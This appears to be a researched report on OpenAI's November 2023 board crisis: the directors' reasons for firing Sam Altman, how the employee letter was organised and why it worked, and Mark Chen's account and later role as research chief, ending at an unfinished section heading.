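# Mark Chen's account of his role in OpenAI's November 2023 board crisis

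## The firing of Sam Altman and Mark Chen's position at OpenAI

Mark Chen is the chief research officer of OpenAI, the San Francisco company behind ChatGPT. He headed one part of its research when the board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, on 17 November 2023. Nearly all of the company's employees threatened to leave, and late on 21 November, Pacific time, the board agreed to take Altman back. People inside OpenAI call this crisis "the blip". Chen described it from the researchers' side two years later in a podcast interview, Core Memory's *How OpenAI Shapes Its Research And What's Next* (2025). Some of the directors who fired Altman have also since explained their decision, in interviews and under oath, and Altman disputes what they say about his honesty.

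### A nonprofit in control of a company

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory whose founders included Altman, Elon Musk, the researcher Ilya Sutskever and the engineer Greg Brockman. Its stated mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across most kinds of work, benefits all of humanity. In 2019 it restructured to raise capital. Investors and employees took stakes in a for-profit business under the nonprofit, and Microsoft invested billions of dollars and supplied much of the computing power. The nonprofit kept control of the business, so the nonprofit's directors decided who ran it.

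In an ordinary company the shareholders elect the directors, but Microsoft had neither a seat on OpenAI's board nor a vote on its chief executive. OpenAI (2023), in its announcement of the firing, called the nonprofit "the overall governing body for all OpenAI activities" and said that most directors were independent and that these directors held no equity. The bylaws let a majority of directors remove any other director by written consent, without warning or a formal meeting.

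Three directors had stepped down earlier in 2023, Fortune (2023) reported: the former congressman Will Hurd, the Neuralink executive Shivon Zilis and the LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman. Nobody replaced them, which left a board of six: Altman, Brockman (the chairman), Sutskever (OpenAI's chief scientist) and three outsiders. The outsiders were Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Four votes were a majority on a board of six but would not have been on a board of nine. The outsiders had only three votes, so they could not act without Sutskever.

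Lawyers in Musk's later lawsuit against OpenAI and Altman questioned Sutskever on 1 October 2025. In the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, he confirms that he had been waiting for a board whose majority was "not obviously friendly with Sam". He said he had considered removing Altman for at least a year, but that "planning" was the wrong word because removing him was not feasible until the board departures.

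### From the firing to the return

At noon on Friday 17 November, Altman joined a video meeting with every director except Brockman, and Sutskever told him he was being fired. Brockman learned in a separate call soon afterwards that he had lost his board seat. O'Brien (2023), in *OpenAI's ex-chairman accuses board of going rogue in firing Altman*, took this sequence from Brockman's posts that night. The board announced that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that it had lost confidence in him. It gave no example, and OpenAI declined to tell reporters what the claim referred to.

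Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. The board expected Brockman to give up the chairmanship but stay on as an employee under her. He resigned within hours, and three senior researchers then also resigned.

Over the weekend the directors looked for a way to stay in control. According to Sutskever, they spoke with the leaders of Anthropic, a rival founded by former OpenAI staff, about a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership. Sutskever did not know which side had approached the other. He opposed the idea, recalled Toner as the most supportive director, and said the talks ended very quickly because of practical obstacles.

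He also described a meeting at which OpenAI's executives told the board that the company would be destroyed unless Altman returned, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with its mission. In his recollection, Toner answered that it would be consistent with the mission. Sutskever could imagine extreme circumstances in which that was true, but thought it was plainly false that weekend. Toner's position is at least coherent, because her duty was to the mission, though it would be a strange one for a director who answered to shareholders, and it can hardly have reassured anyone whose job and savings depended on the company.

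On Sunday 19 November the board replaced Murati, who was by then working to bring Altman and Brockman back, with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch. *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*, a newsletter account of the shake-up, reports that Shear threatened to resign unless the directors produced evidence of Altman's wrongdoing. On Monday most of the staff, including Sutskever, signed the employee letter demanding that the board resign. Late on Tuesday the two sides agreed on Altman's return. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed and was joined by Bret Taylor, a former Salesforce executive who became chairman, and the economist Lawrence Summers. Altman and Brockman did not get their board seats back, and Altman accepted an outside investigation.

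### The case against Altman

The directors explained their decision more fully over the next two and a half years. Toner gave the shortest version in video testimony at the trial of Musk's lawsuit in May 2026. She said there was "no single cause" but a pattern of behaviour concerning Altman's "honesty and candor, his resistance of board oversight" (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'*).

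Some of the complaints concerned things Altman had not told the board. Toner said in a 2024 interview that the directors learned of ChatGPT's release on Twitter (Hetzner, 2024, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*). Another complaint concerned the OpenAI Startup Fund, a $175 million investment vehicle. Futurism's *Trial by Fire* recounts that a director heard by chance in the summer of 2023 that the fund's payouts looked odd, and that the board found out months later that Altman personally owned the fund. The article draws on a book by Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey, who used insiders' accounts. Altman said the ownership was temporary and related to tax.

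Hagey also reports that OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint safety board that was supposed to approve new releases. In the winter of 2022 Altman told the directors that this board had approved three somewhat controversial enhancements to GPT-4, but Toner later found that it had approved only one. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of Hagey's findings, adds that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the safety board's approval and that Altman had not told the directors.

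The remaining complaints came from inside the executive team. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz goes through Hagey's account point by point in *OpenAI #12*. Murati objected that Brockman, who reported to her, went over her head to Altman whenever they disagreed. After she raised her complaints, Altman brought the head of human resources to their one-to-one meetings until she said she would not take her feedback to the board. Altman had also promised both Sutskever and Jakub Pachocki, then the director of research, that they could set the company's research direction, and the confusion led to months of lost work. In his deposition, Sutskever said more mildly that Altman had told the two of them "conflicting things about the way the company would be run".

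Mowshowitz, who thinks the board was right to fire Altman, gives most weight to what happened after Toner published an article in October 2023 that was critical of OpenAI. Altman allegedly told Sutskever that McCauley wanted Toner off the board because of it, though McCauley had said no such thing. If that is accurate, Altman misled one director about another to remove a third. Sutskever himself, however, thought the article was "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director to have written, and at one point he supported asking Toner to leave.

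The outside directors received much of this in writing. Either D'Angelo or all three of the outside directors asked Sutskever for screenshots, and he wrote a 52-page memo whose first page accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". Sutskever sent it as a disappearing email because he feared leaks, and kept it from Altman because he expected Altman to "find a way to make [the discussions with the directors] disappear". He also wrote a memo about Brockman. Most or all of the screenshots in the Altman memo came from Murati, with whom Sutskever had discussed removing Altman "for a long time", according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026).

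The memo is weak because of that reliance on one colleague. For example, Sutskever wrote in it that the start-up incubator Y Combinator had pushed Altman out for similar behaviour. Under questioning, he said he had heard this from Murati, who was relaying a conversation with Brad Lightcap, another executive. He never asked Lightcap about it. He also accused Altman in the memo of misreporting a lawyer's opinion on whether GPT-4 Turbo needed a safety review, but he had not spoken to the lawyer and did not know whether the review had taken place. He suggested people for the directors to talk to, but knew of no discussion among the directors about doing so. He called the process "rushed" and attributed this to the board's inexperience.

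OpenAI's lawyer drew out these admissions, and Sutskever still held a financial interest in the company and believed that it was probably paying his legal fees. But he did not take back the accusations. Asked whether he had since learned facts that changed his view of the safety-review matter, he said no, but that he had learned the importance of first-hand knowledge. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman's trustworthiness* (2026) offers some support for the accusations, describing memos with similar allegations by Dario Amodei, who had left OpenAI years before the firing. Amodei is hardly a neutral witness either, since he now runs Anthropic.

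### Why the staff heard so little

Few employees knew any of this on 17 November, and the board did not tell them. Hagey, quoted by the blogger Reece (2025), writes that the directors kept silent because they felt unable to reveal that Murati had supplied some of their most detailed evidence. They had counted on her to calm the staff while they searched for a permanent chief executive. Instead she was soon "leading her colleagues in a revolt against the board".

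The explanation plausibly accounts for the directors' silence towards the staff but, as Mowshowitz points out, not towards Murati, whom they asked to take over without telling her why they had fired Altman. Misjudgement probably played a part too, since Sutskever testified that he had not expected employees "to feel strongly either way".

### Altman's reply and the outside review

Altman rejects the accusation of dishonesty. "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson," he told the jury on 12 May 2026, and he disagreed with witnesses who had described him otherwise. Six days later the jury found that Musk had sued too late, so the verdict did not settle whether Altman was honest. Altman has also said that he first meant to accept the firing and that other people began the fight to bring him back. Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI #16* that the New Yorker's reporting differs, describing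 how Altman began planning his return with advisers at his house in San Francisco.

The law firm WilmerHale finished its outside investigation in March 2024. It concluded that the directors had been free to dismiss Altman, but that his conduct "did not mandate removal". It attributed the firing to a loss of trust, and ruled out concerns about product safety, the pace of development, OpenAI's finances or its statements to investors. Conduct can justify a dismissal without requiring one, so the conclusion does not support Fortune's (2024) reading that the board should not have fired him. Nor does it clear Altman of the particular allegations, since OpenAI published only a summary, which did not explain why the directors had lost trust in him. The finding on product safety is consistent with Hagey's reporting, because the directors' complaint over GPT-4 was that Altman had misinformed them about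 approvals, which is a matter of candour even if the product is harmless.

### Mark Chen in November 2023

Chen came to AI from finance. He graduated from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 2012 with a degree in mathematics with computer science, then spent five or six years as a quantitative trader, building algorithms to trade shares and futures. In Arm's *Tech Unheard Episode 7*, a podcast interview, he said he had grown dissatisfied with an industry in which the same competitors just got a little faster each year. He became interested in AI when DeepMind's AlphaGo program beat a champion Go player, and he taught himself by reproducing a well-known system that learned to play Atari games. He joined OpenAI in 2018, when it was still purely a nonprofit and had, as he remembers it, about 20 people.

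His early work there included Image GPT, which generated pictures with the kind of model OpenAI used for text, by treating pixels like words. He then led the team that created DALL·E, which makes images from written descriptions. He also led the development of Codex, the code-writing model behind GitHub's Copilot assistant, and the team that gave GPT-4 the ability to interpret images. By late 2023 he was also responsible for reasoning, meaning models that work through a problem in steps before they answer. He told Core Memory that the work on reasoning had been "a very unpopular bet at the time".

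MIT Technology Review's speaker biography, *Mark Chen*, gives his title as Head of Frontiers Research. The OECD's speaker page, also titled *Mark Chen*, gives it as Head of Multimodal and Frontiers Research. Both are undated but mention GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. Arm's host used the shorter title for the post Chen held before he became chief research officer. Head of Frontiers Research is therefore the most likely title for the week of the crisis.

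Neither biography names Chen's manager. The board's announcement described Murati as already leading research, product and safety, so Chen reported to her, perhaps indirectly. He was not on the board and had no vote on Altman's future. There is also no sign that he had seen the case against Altman. Sutskever testified that before the memo went to the board, he showed it to nobody else at OpenAI, except possibly Murati.

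## What Chen has said about the crisis

Chen talked about the crisis with the journalist Ashlee Vance in a 98-minute episode of Vance's podcast, Core Memory, released on 1 December 2025. The episode's page on a podcast app, *OpenAI's Research Chief On The Soup Wars, Poker And The Next Models* (2025), lists the crisis, which it calls the "blip", among the subjects but gives no details of what Chen said about it.

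Chen does not bring up the crisis in the first 41 minutes of the conversation, where the free transcript ends. The transcript therefore does not show how he heard of the firing, what he did for worried colleagues, or what he thought of Sutskever and the other directors. It also gives no basis for saying that he started, wrote, circulated or signed the employee letter. Any such claim needs support from the rest of the recording or from another witness.

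The opening part gives some idea of what Chen cared about at OpenAI. He told Core Memory that the company's spirit was to advance research towards artificial general intelligence "at all costs", though safely, "of course". When Vance asked whether that culture had survived since 2018, he answered, "It's still there." He also dated OpenAI's bet on reasoning models to "more than two years ago". If that date is right, he stood to lose a young and unpopular research programme when the board fired Altman, and had good reason to want the staff to stay together, regardless of who was right about Altman. This is an inference from the dates, and Chen does not draw the connection there.

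### His other interviews

The published descriptions of Chen's other long interviews do not mention the crisis. He appeared on OpenAI's podcast in July 2025 with Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, and the chapter list includes the origin of ChatGPT's name and the company's "Do Things" culture but not the firing. The description of a16z's *From Vibe Coding to Vibe Researching* (2025), in which he appeared with Pachocki, is about GPT-5 and automated research. Latent Space's *OpenAI's Research Playbook* (2026) is described as a conversation about scaling, reasoning and model evaluation, and Arm's summary covers his career and research. Chen could still have mentioned the crisis in passing in any of these interviews, since such short summaries leave out most of what was said.

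### How far to trust his account

Vance is a friendly interviewer. According to Fortune's coverage at the time, he posted that the firing was "like Apple firing Steve Jobs", except that the iPhone was already a bestseller. He told Chen on air that he had got to know him over the previous couple of years, and recalled watching him play poker at an event whose details they had to keep secret. Vance first came across Pachocki at a coding competition before OpenAI existed. He is also writing a book about OpenAI and has sold the film rights, according to TBPN Digest's *Ashlee Vance launches Core Memory* (2025), so he has a reason to stay on good terms with the company's leaders.

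Vance has defended his approach, saying that he does not want to be "a propagandist" but starts from curiosity, whereas most of the technology stories he reads seem to start from hostility (Roush (2025), in *Vance on what's wrong with tech coverage*). A curious interviewer probably gets more out of Chen than a hostile one would, but seems less likely to press him on whether the directors had a case.

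Chen became chief research officer under Altman in March 2025, and a senior executive has little to gain from reopening the question of whether his boss deserved to be fired. Early in the interview, when discussing Meta's attempts to recruit his staff, he said he wanted to "tell this story from OpenAI's point of view", and he probably tells the story of the crisis from the same point of view. Two years is also long enough for people who went through something together to settle on a common version of it. Chen should be most reliable on what he did that weekend, and less so on how many colleagues signed the letter or how quickly, which records from the time can establish better than memory.

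The written versions of the interview do not always agree. In the transcript, Chen says that even people "who have left for Meta" do not expect the company to reach artificial general intelligence first. Roytburg (2025), in *Inside Silicon Valley's 'soup wars'*, quotes him as saying this of people "who have offers from Meta", which is a weaker claim. A similar error in his account of the crisis could suggest that he helped write the letter when he had said only that he passed it around, so it is worth checking the audio before quoting him on the crisis.

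Chen's account, even if accurate, is limited evidence about the firing because he took no part in the board's deliberations. He was well placed to see how frightened the researchers were and how they responded, but not to judge whether Altman had misled the directors.

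## How the employee letter was organised and why it worked

The first researchers resigned on the night of Friday 17 November, before there was a letter to sign. They were Jakub Pachocki, the director of research, Szymon Sidor, and Aleksander Madry, who led a team studying the risks of advanced models. They would have been hard to replace. The newsletter SemiAnalysis counted Pachocki and Sidor among the key leaders of the work on GPT-4 and GPT-5. That weekend, Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, wrote in an email that a "whole horde" of employees had told Altman and Brockman they would resign, according to GeekWire's review of more than 200 documents from Musk's lawsuit.

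### From backyard meetings to a petition

Brockman remembers staff "just streaming out of the office" after the firing. They cancelled their Thanksgiving plans, met in homes around the San Francisco Bay Area and packed into backyards to hear speeches about what to do next, according to Briefly's summary of his recollections, *OpenAI's president talks about the 5 chaotic days after Sam Altman's firing*.

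By Saturday morning there was also a plan for a replacement company called Phoenix. Brockman described in a 2026 podcast interview how the plan took shape at Altman's house. The episode's page, Farnam Street's *Greg Brockman*, calls Phoenix a "backup" company. The Information reported at the time that Altman was already discussing a new AI venture and that some staff were interested in joining, which fits Brockman's account. If Brockman has the day right, Altman's stated intention to accept the firing lasted less than a day.

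The directors heard that Altman and Brockman were also calling employees and telling them, "There's been an evil coup." McCauley said this in a video deposition shown to the jury, Piedmont Exedra reported. Her evidence is second-hand, so the wording may be wrong, but it would be surprising if the two men had made no calls.

On Sunday night, Sutskever told employees that Altman would not return. The Information, citing one source, reported that dozens then announced internally that they were quitting. Wired reported in *OpenAI Staff Threaten to Quit Unless Board Resigns* that some staff stayed up all night debating what to do.

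Altman and Murati exchanged 78 text messages between early Sunday evening and Monday morning, which later became evidence in Musk's case. Altman asked whether it was time to send the board the employees' letter, and Murati replied that it "wouldn't matter" because the directors "don't care if everyone quits" (Field, 2026, *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster*). Altman therefore knew about a letter before the board received it. A draft may have existed by then, but the published version mentions a subsidiary that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had only just announced, so staff finished it after midnight.

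Murati was the first to sign. Early on Monday she texted Scott that they were "close to having the board resign" and that Sutskever had "signed our petition". The word "our" suggests that she saw herself as one of the organisers, which fits Hagey's description of her leading a revolt, but it does not show that she wrote the letter. Neither Field nor Wired's report, which printed the full text, names who drafted or circulated it. Staff seem to have collected signatures in a shared online document, since Brockman says the rush to sign temporarily crashed Google Docs.

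### The demands and the charge against the board

The staff wanted every current director to resign and Altman and Brockman to return. They also asked for "two new lead independent directors" and suggested Taylor and the former director Hurd. They wrote that they "may choose to resign" if the board refused, and join the new Microsoft subsidiary under Altman and Brockman, where Microsoft had assured them there were jobs for everyone. That wording didn't commit anyone to leaving, but two sentences later the signers said they "will take this step imminently" unless the board met their demands.

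In their letter, the staff complained about the directors' conduct but did not claim that Altman had been honest with the board. They wrote that the way the board had removed Altman and Brockman "jeopardized all of this work", that the directors had negotiated in bad faith, and that they had replaced Murati within two days. They also quoted Toner's remark that destroying the company would be consistent with the mission.

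The signers wrote that the directors had "never provided any written evidence" for their allegations. Two of the signers, Sutskever and Murati, had supplied much of the written evidence. Murati had also heard the board's reasons in person. At about 2:30 on Monday morning, she texted Altman that the directors had "walked me through all the reasons". The complaint could still be literally true if the directors never gave the executives a document.

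Toner's testimony also complicates the complaint about Murati's replacement. She said Murati did not want to serve as interim chief executive unless the board could "legitimize" its decision. Toner thought Murati failed to see that her own support would have made it legitimate.

### How quickly people signed

The letter had around 500 signatures when it became public on Monday morning, according to Engadget's *Most of OpenAI's staff threatens to quit unless the board resigns* (2023), which cites Wired and the journalist Kara Swisher. Swisher posted that 505 of 700 employees had signed. NBC News later reported about 667 of about 770, according to AllSides' *Hundreds of OpenAI employees threaten to follow Altman to Microsoft* (2023). By 2:33 pm Eastern time, Engadget had updated its article with Bloomberg's count of more than 700. Wired's count at 5:10 pm was 738 of around 770, or nearly 96%,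 and Field puts the eventual total above 750.

These counts were taken at different times as the number of signatures rose, so they do not contradict one another. Reports do differ on the size of the staff. Swisher's 505 signatures are 72% of 700 employees but 66% of 770. With either staff size, the more than 230 people who signed between her post and 5:10 pm could already see that most of their colleagues had signed.

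### Why the threat was credible

The directors had already held out against a smaller threat. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* reports that at one meeting, Murati and other executives gave them 30 minutes to explain the firing or resign, and said the executive team would quit otherwise. By Monday, nearly the whole staff was threatening to leave, and Microsoft had offered to take them.

Microsoft had started preparing on Saturday. That evening Nadella sent Altman a message from Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, who had the legal papers for a new subsidiary ready to file on Monday morning. Nadella later confirmed in a deposition that Microsoft estimated it would cost roughly $25 billion to absorb the OpenAI team and match their pay and unvested equity. *'Sideshow' concerns and billionaire dreams* (Heath, 2026) describes a text in which Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, put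 the cost of paying employees for their equity at $25 billion, or $29 billion with Sutskever's vested shares. Even the lower figure averages more than $30 million each for 770 employees, although the shares were surely very unequal. The letter mentions only jobs, so it is unclear how many signers knew about the money.

Employees who walk out together normally lose their pay and their project. Microsoft was ready to cover the pay, and it supplied much of OpenAI's computing power. It also had rights to OpenAI's technology, except for artificial general intelligence, according to a filing by Musk's lawyers that Heath quotes. So researchers who moved to Microsoft could probably have continued much of their work.

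Toner testified at the trial that Microsoft's involvement "significantly increased the credibility of employees' threats" and gave Altman more leverage (Luciano-Adams, 2026, *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI*). She said Microsoft's offer also "changed the calculus" for the directors about how best to pursue the nonprofit's mission. As a defeated director, she had some reason to blame Microsoft, but her account is plausible because she was one of the people the staff were threatening. Nadella testified that he made the offer because staff were already planning to leave en masse. Both accounts can be right, because the staff's plans to leave may have prompted an offer that then made leaving easier.

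Few people had experience of training models like GPT-4, and competitors wanted them. Google had been trying to hire OpenAI staff since the firing, and Jones (2023) reported in *Sharks are circling OpenAI on the hunt for AI talent* that Salesforce's chief executive, Marc Benioff, was also trying to recruit them. On Monday morning Murati asked Nadella for a public statement of support so that "we don't lose researchers to Demis or Elon", meaning Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Musk. The board could probably have survived losing many other employees, but losing a few dozen leading researchers might have crippled the company.

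Signing also became safer as more people did it. The first signers risked dismissal if the board won, but once 500 had signed, the board could not punish them without wrecking the company. Each new name also made staying behind less attractive, because a job and equity at OpenAI would be worth much less if most colleagues left. At some point even an employee with no opinion about Altman was better off signing. Game theorists call this a coordination game, in which each person's best choice depends on how many others make the same choice, so support can build very quickly once it passes a certain level.

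Shortly before the letter came out, Sutskever posted that he deeply regretted his part in the board's actions, and he then signed the letter. Farnam Street's summary of Brockman's interview describes this post as the moment that "changed everything". With Altman and Brockman gone, the three outside directors still held three of the four votes. But they had lost the only AI researcher on their side, and with him probably their best chance of persuading the research staff to stay.

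The directors still did not give in at once. A person with direct knowledge of the negotiations said in The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023) that they were prepared to test whether staff would really quit. Someone at a venture fund that had invested in OpenAI told the newspaper that legal action could come the next day. The two sides settled on Tuesday, but staff did not get everything they had asked for, since D'Angelo kept his seat and Hurd did not return.

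Microsoft also influenced the settlement, so it is hard to say how much the letter achieved by itself. Nadella and Scott commented on possible directors in texts with Altman, and Scott gave one candidate a "strong strong no". Microsoft's offer strengthened the staff's threat, but the company had no vote on the board and would have had little influence over the directors without that threat.

### Did the signatures show conviction?

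The board gave way before anyone who signed had to carry out the threat. The best evidence of loyalty to Altman therefore comes from people who acted before Microsoft's offer was public. Pachocki, Madry and Sidor resigned on Friday, and dozens more announced on Sunday night that they were leaving. Employees risked less by posting on social media. On Saturday night most employees publicly showed their support, many by posting hearts, and on Sunday night dozens posted that "OpenAI is nothing without its people".

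Sutskever is the clearest example of someone who signed for another reason. When asked in his deposition why he had stopped supporting the firing, he answered, "Because I thought that OpenAI would be destroyed." Fortune (2026) reports that he gave much the same reason for signing the letter when he testified in May 2026. He had not withdrawn his accusations against Altman. Over the weekend, staff had also pressed him to change sides. Lightcap's two figures imply that Sutskever's vested shares were worth about $4 billion.

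Other employees also had money at stake. Thrive Capital, an investment firm, was leading a tender offer that valued OpenAI at $86 billion and was due to close in early December. The buyers had not yet sent the money, and Fortune (2023) judged the deal "as good as dead" without Altman. Confino (2023), in *OpenAI's meltdown*, wrote that Altman's departure could cost employees "a spectacular payout". The deal gave employees a good reason to prefer Altman's return to a move to Microsoft. But nearly everyone shared this motive, so it is not evidence of who acted on it. It also does not explain the Friday resignations, which probably put the researchers' own payouts at risk.

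The evidence for peer pressure is mostly circumstantial. Murati's name was at the top of the list and other executives had signed early, so employees could see what their bosses wanted. If Altman won, the few missing names would also stand out. Such pressure may explain some of the later signatures, but not the several hundred staff had collected by the time the letter became public.

Anger at the board's silence is better documented. According to Confino, employees learned of the firing from the public announcement, and Wired reported that many were frustrated by how little the board told them. The letter is largely about this. An employee who doubted Altman could still sign it in good conscience if they thought the directors had handled the firing badly.

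Some people who agreed that the directors should go did not sign the letter. Mowshowitz writes in *OpenAI #8* that Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher, thought the board should have resigned but disliked details of the letter, particularly that it did not call for the new board to be independent. The staff had asked for two independent directors but set no such condition for the rest.

A 2023 OpenAI paper on interpretability, the study of how models work internally, had ten authors, nine of whom were apparently still at the company. Only five of the nine were on the published list when it had 702 names, which was also well below the rate of about 91% for all staff. If each employee had independently had a 91% chance of signing, the chance of four or more of the nine being missing would have been less than 1%. However, co-authors influence one another, and at least 36 more employees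 signed that day. One of the missing four was Jan Leike, who helped lead OpenAI's work on controlling future AI systems and had publicly called for the board to resign. The low count suggests that this group had reservations about the letter, but it is poor evidence that they supported the board.

The evidence suggests that anger at the board and fear for the company persuaded more people to sign than devotion to Altman did, and that money and peer pressure helped persuade the rest. No survey of the signers exists to test this judgement about their motives.

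### Chen's place in the record

Wired's report, Field's account of the text messages and GeekWire's account of the crisis do not mention Chen. This is weak evidence that he played no part. GeekWire used court documents that Musk's lawyers had selected and filed to support their case, and the lawyers had little reason to include a research manager's activities. The published list of signatories could show whether Chen had signed by Monday afternoon, but not whether he helped write or circulate the letter.

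Chen does not discuss the crisis in the transcribed part of his Core Memory interview, so these sources neither confirm nor contradict him. They do add two likely reasons why he wanted the researchers to stay together: three of the most senior had resigned on the first night, and Google was trying to hire others.

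## Chen's later leadership and the effort to keep researchers

Ten months after the crisis, Chen was running OpenAI's research with Pachocki, largely because the people above him had left. The crisis explains some of those departures better than others.

### The departures of 2024

Sutskever resigned in May 2024 and founded his own AI company. The crisis was probably a major reason, since he had lost his board seat and was working for a man he had accused of lying, but he did not say so himself. In his farewell message he praised Altman, Brockman and Murati, as well as the research leadership of Pachocki, who succeeded him as chief scientist.

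Jan Leike resigned the same week. He and Sutskever had led the superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI smarter than people, and OpenAI dissolved it after they left. Leike wrote that OpenAI had put products ahead of safety and that his team had struggled to get computing power. The dispute was more about resources than about the firing, and in 2023 Leike had called for the directors to resign.

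On 25 September 2024, Murati, chief research officer Bob McGrew, and Barret Zoph, a vice president of research, announced that they were leaving. Hetzner (2024) reports in *Sam Altman says it’s relentless and all-consuming to run OpenAI teams* that Altman presented the departures as amicable and uncoordinated. Altman made Chen senior vice president of research and told staff that Chen had long been the intended successor to McGrew, though the change had come sooner than planned. Chen became chief research officer in March 2025.

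McGrew's departure helped Chen's career the most and had the weakest connection to the crisis. Hetzner's report does not link it to the firing. Murati had a clearer reason to leave because she had supplied much of the evidence against Altman, but she had also worked for his return and stayed another ten months.

Hetzner compares the departures with the crisis, mainly to show a contrast. Murati had shared the slogan "OpenAI is nothing without its people" in November 2023, and Hetzner wrote that by the following September it appeared to be "aging poorly". Only three of the eleven founders remained. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former researcher, said that half of the safety staff had left within several months. Hetzner also describes another possible cause of the departures, which was OpenAI's plan to end the nonprofit's control and raise money at a reported valuation of $150 billion. That plan presumably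 suited the staff who wanted to sell products better than those who had joined for the original mission.

Less than two weeks before Chen's promotion, OpenAI released o1, the first public result of the reasoning work he had helped to lead. Altman might have promoted him as a reward for loyalty, but that work was a better qualification. Signing the employee letter would hardly have made Chen stand out, since nearly everyone had signed it.

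### Running research with Pachocki

Pachocki sets the long-term direction of research, while Chen sets priorities with him and is responsible for execution. Every one to two months they go through a spreadsheet of about 300 projects, try to understand each one, and rank them. Chen told Core Memory that people in an organisation of 500 need to know what the priorities are, and that he and Pachocki convey them partly through how they divide computing power. He said more of it goes to exploratory research than to training the finished models.

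By June 2026, OpenAI's research leaders were trying to be more directive. Chen told Latent Space that they gave large blocks of computing power to a few main bets, perhaps three to five for each part of the research organisation. Managers also got a flexible pool of computing power for projects they believed in.

The single project ranking by both research heads seems to address the earlier confusion over whether Sutskever or Pachocki set the research direction. Chen doesn't describe it that way, and any laboratory with 300 projects and too few chips would need a similar ranking.

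Their shared interest in reasoning models seems to predate the crisis. Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, dates the first convincing results to mid-2023 and recalls spending the night of those results at the office with "Szymon", evidently Szymon Sidor. This supports Chen's dating of the reasoning bet. Pachocki and Sidor, who both worked on those models, were among the three researchers who resigned on the night of the firing, so their resignations probably threatened Chen's programme directly.

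Chen still speaks warmly of Sutskever. He told Arm that he had joined OpenAI as a resident, a trainee without a doctorate in the field, and was grateful that Sutskever "took a bet on me" and taught him machine learning. In the Latent Space interview, he credited Sutskever and Pachocki with believing in reasoning models early. He expressed no resentment in these interviews over Sutskever's part in the firing.

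### Meta's recruiting campaign

In 2025 Meta tried to hire OpenAI's researchers, and Chen had to persuade them to stay, this time as head of the whole research organisation. He says that Meta approached half of his direct reports before it had hired anyone from OpenAI, and that all of them declined. The Wall Street Journal reported that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had also tried to recruit Chen, who stayed.

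Meta had more success with others. By late June it had hired several researchers, including Trapit Bansal and three people who had helped to launch OpenAI's Zurich office. On 28 June, in a Slack message to staff that Wired obtained, Chen wrote that he felt "as if someone has broken into our home and stolen something". *'I’ll fight to keep every one of you'* (Ngo, 2025) reports that he asked staff to trust that the leadership had not been "sitting idly by". The title quotes Chen, although he added that he would not keep people if it meant being unfair to others. He also promised to revise pay, and *Inside OpenAI’s scramble to keep top minds* (Gülen, 2025) also reports this promise.

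Burglary is an odd comparison. Researchers are free to leave, as nearly all of OpenAI's staff had reminded the board in 2023.

Five months later Chen described a narrower aim. "The game is not to retain every single person in the org," he told Core Memory. He said OpenAI had to work out which people it needed most, keep them, and trust its ability to develop new talent. He had also told the research staff that OpenAI would not match Meta's offers "dollar for dollar". OpenAI could still keep its promise to revise pay by paying more than before but less than Meta. But Chen's new aim was a retreat from fighting for everyone, and it came after Meta had hired some of OpenAI's researchers.

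The transcript contains no aim for 2023 to compare with this one. But Chen's statements changed between June and December 2025, and Meta's campaign explains that change better than the board crisis two years earlier.

Chen's best evidence that the approach worked is that people were happy to stay for a fraction of what Meta offered. Roytburg took him to mean that researchers stay out of conviction. Turning down money is better evidence of conviction than what they tell their boss, but Chen's own phrase was that people "really believe in the upside", and for employees with equity the upside includes the value of their shares. Ten months after the crisis, OpenAI was seeking money at a much higher valuation than in the 2023 tender offer, so employees who had stayed already knew that staying could be profitable.

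Chen has told the best-known story from this period in two ways. In December 2025 he said that Zuckerberg had delivered soup to OpenAI researchers he wanted to hire, and that he himself had delivered soup to people OpenAI was recruiting from Meta. In June 2026 he told Latent Space that he had taken soup to "our own researchers" and thought that OpenAI "came out on top". He may well have done both, but only in the later version was the soup a way to keep staff. The difference is a small example of how his stories can shift within seven months.

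### Who left and who came back

Chen told Core Memory that OpenAI had done "a phenomenal job" of keeping its key people. On 5 January 2026, five weeks after the episode came out, Jerry Tworek, who was clearly one of them, announced that he was leaving. He had joined in 2019, when OpenAI had about thirty employees, and had worked on its reasoning models since before o1, according to Core Memory's *He Left OpenAI To Think Bigger* (2026).

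*Senior staff departing OpenAI as firm prioritizes ChatGPT development* reports that Tworek had appealed for more computing power before he left, and that other senior researchers also left amid disputes over resources and research direction. The article also includes a complaint that life outside the central teams "becomes increasingly political". Chen rejected this picture, replying that long-term research still took up most of OpenAI's computing power and investment, with hundreds of projects that researchers had started themselves.

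Even if Chen's reply is accurate, Tworek could have had good reason to leave, because a large research budget does little for someone whose own project ranks low. Chen had told Core Memory that the hardest decisions were about the projects "we just can't fund right now". Ranking projects helps OpenAI concentrate its effort, but it also gives researchers with low-ranked projects a reason to leave, and would do so even if the board had never fired Altman.

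The following week, Zoph, Luke Metz and Sam Schoenholz returned to OpenAI from Thinking Machines, the start-up that Murati had founded after leaving. It isn't obvious that Chen deserves credit for this. According to Fortune (2026), Zoph would report to Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, and the other two would report to Zoph.

### Did the crisis shape his methods?

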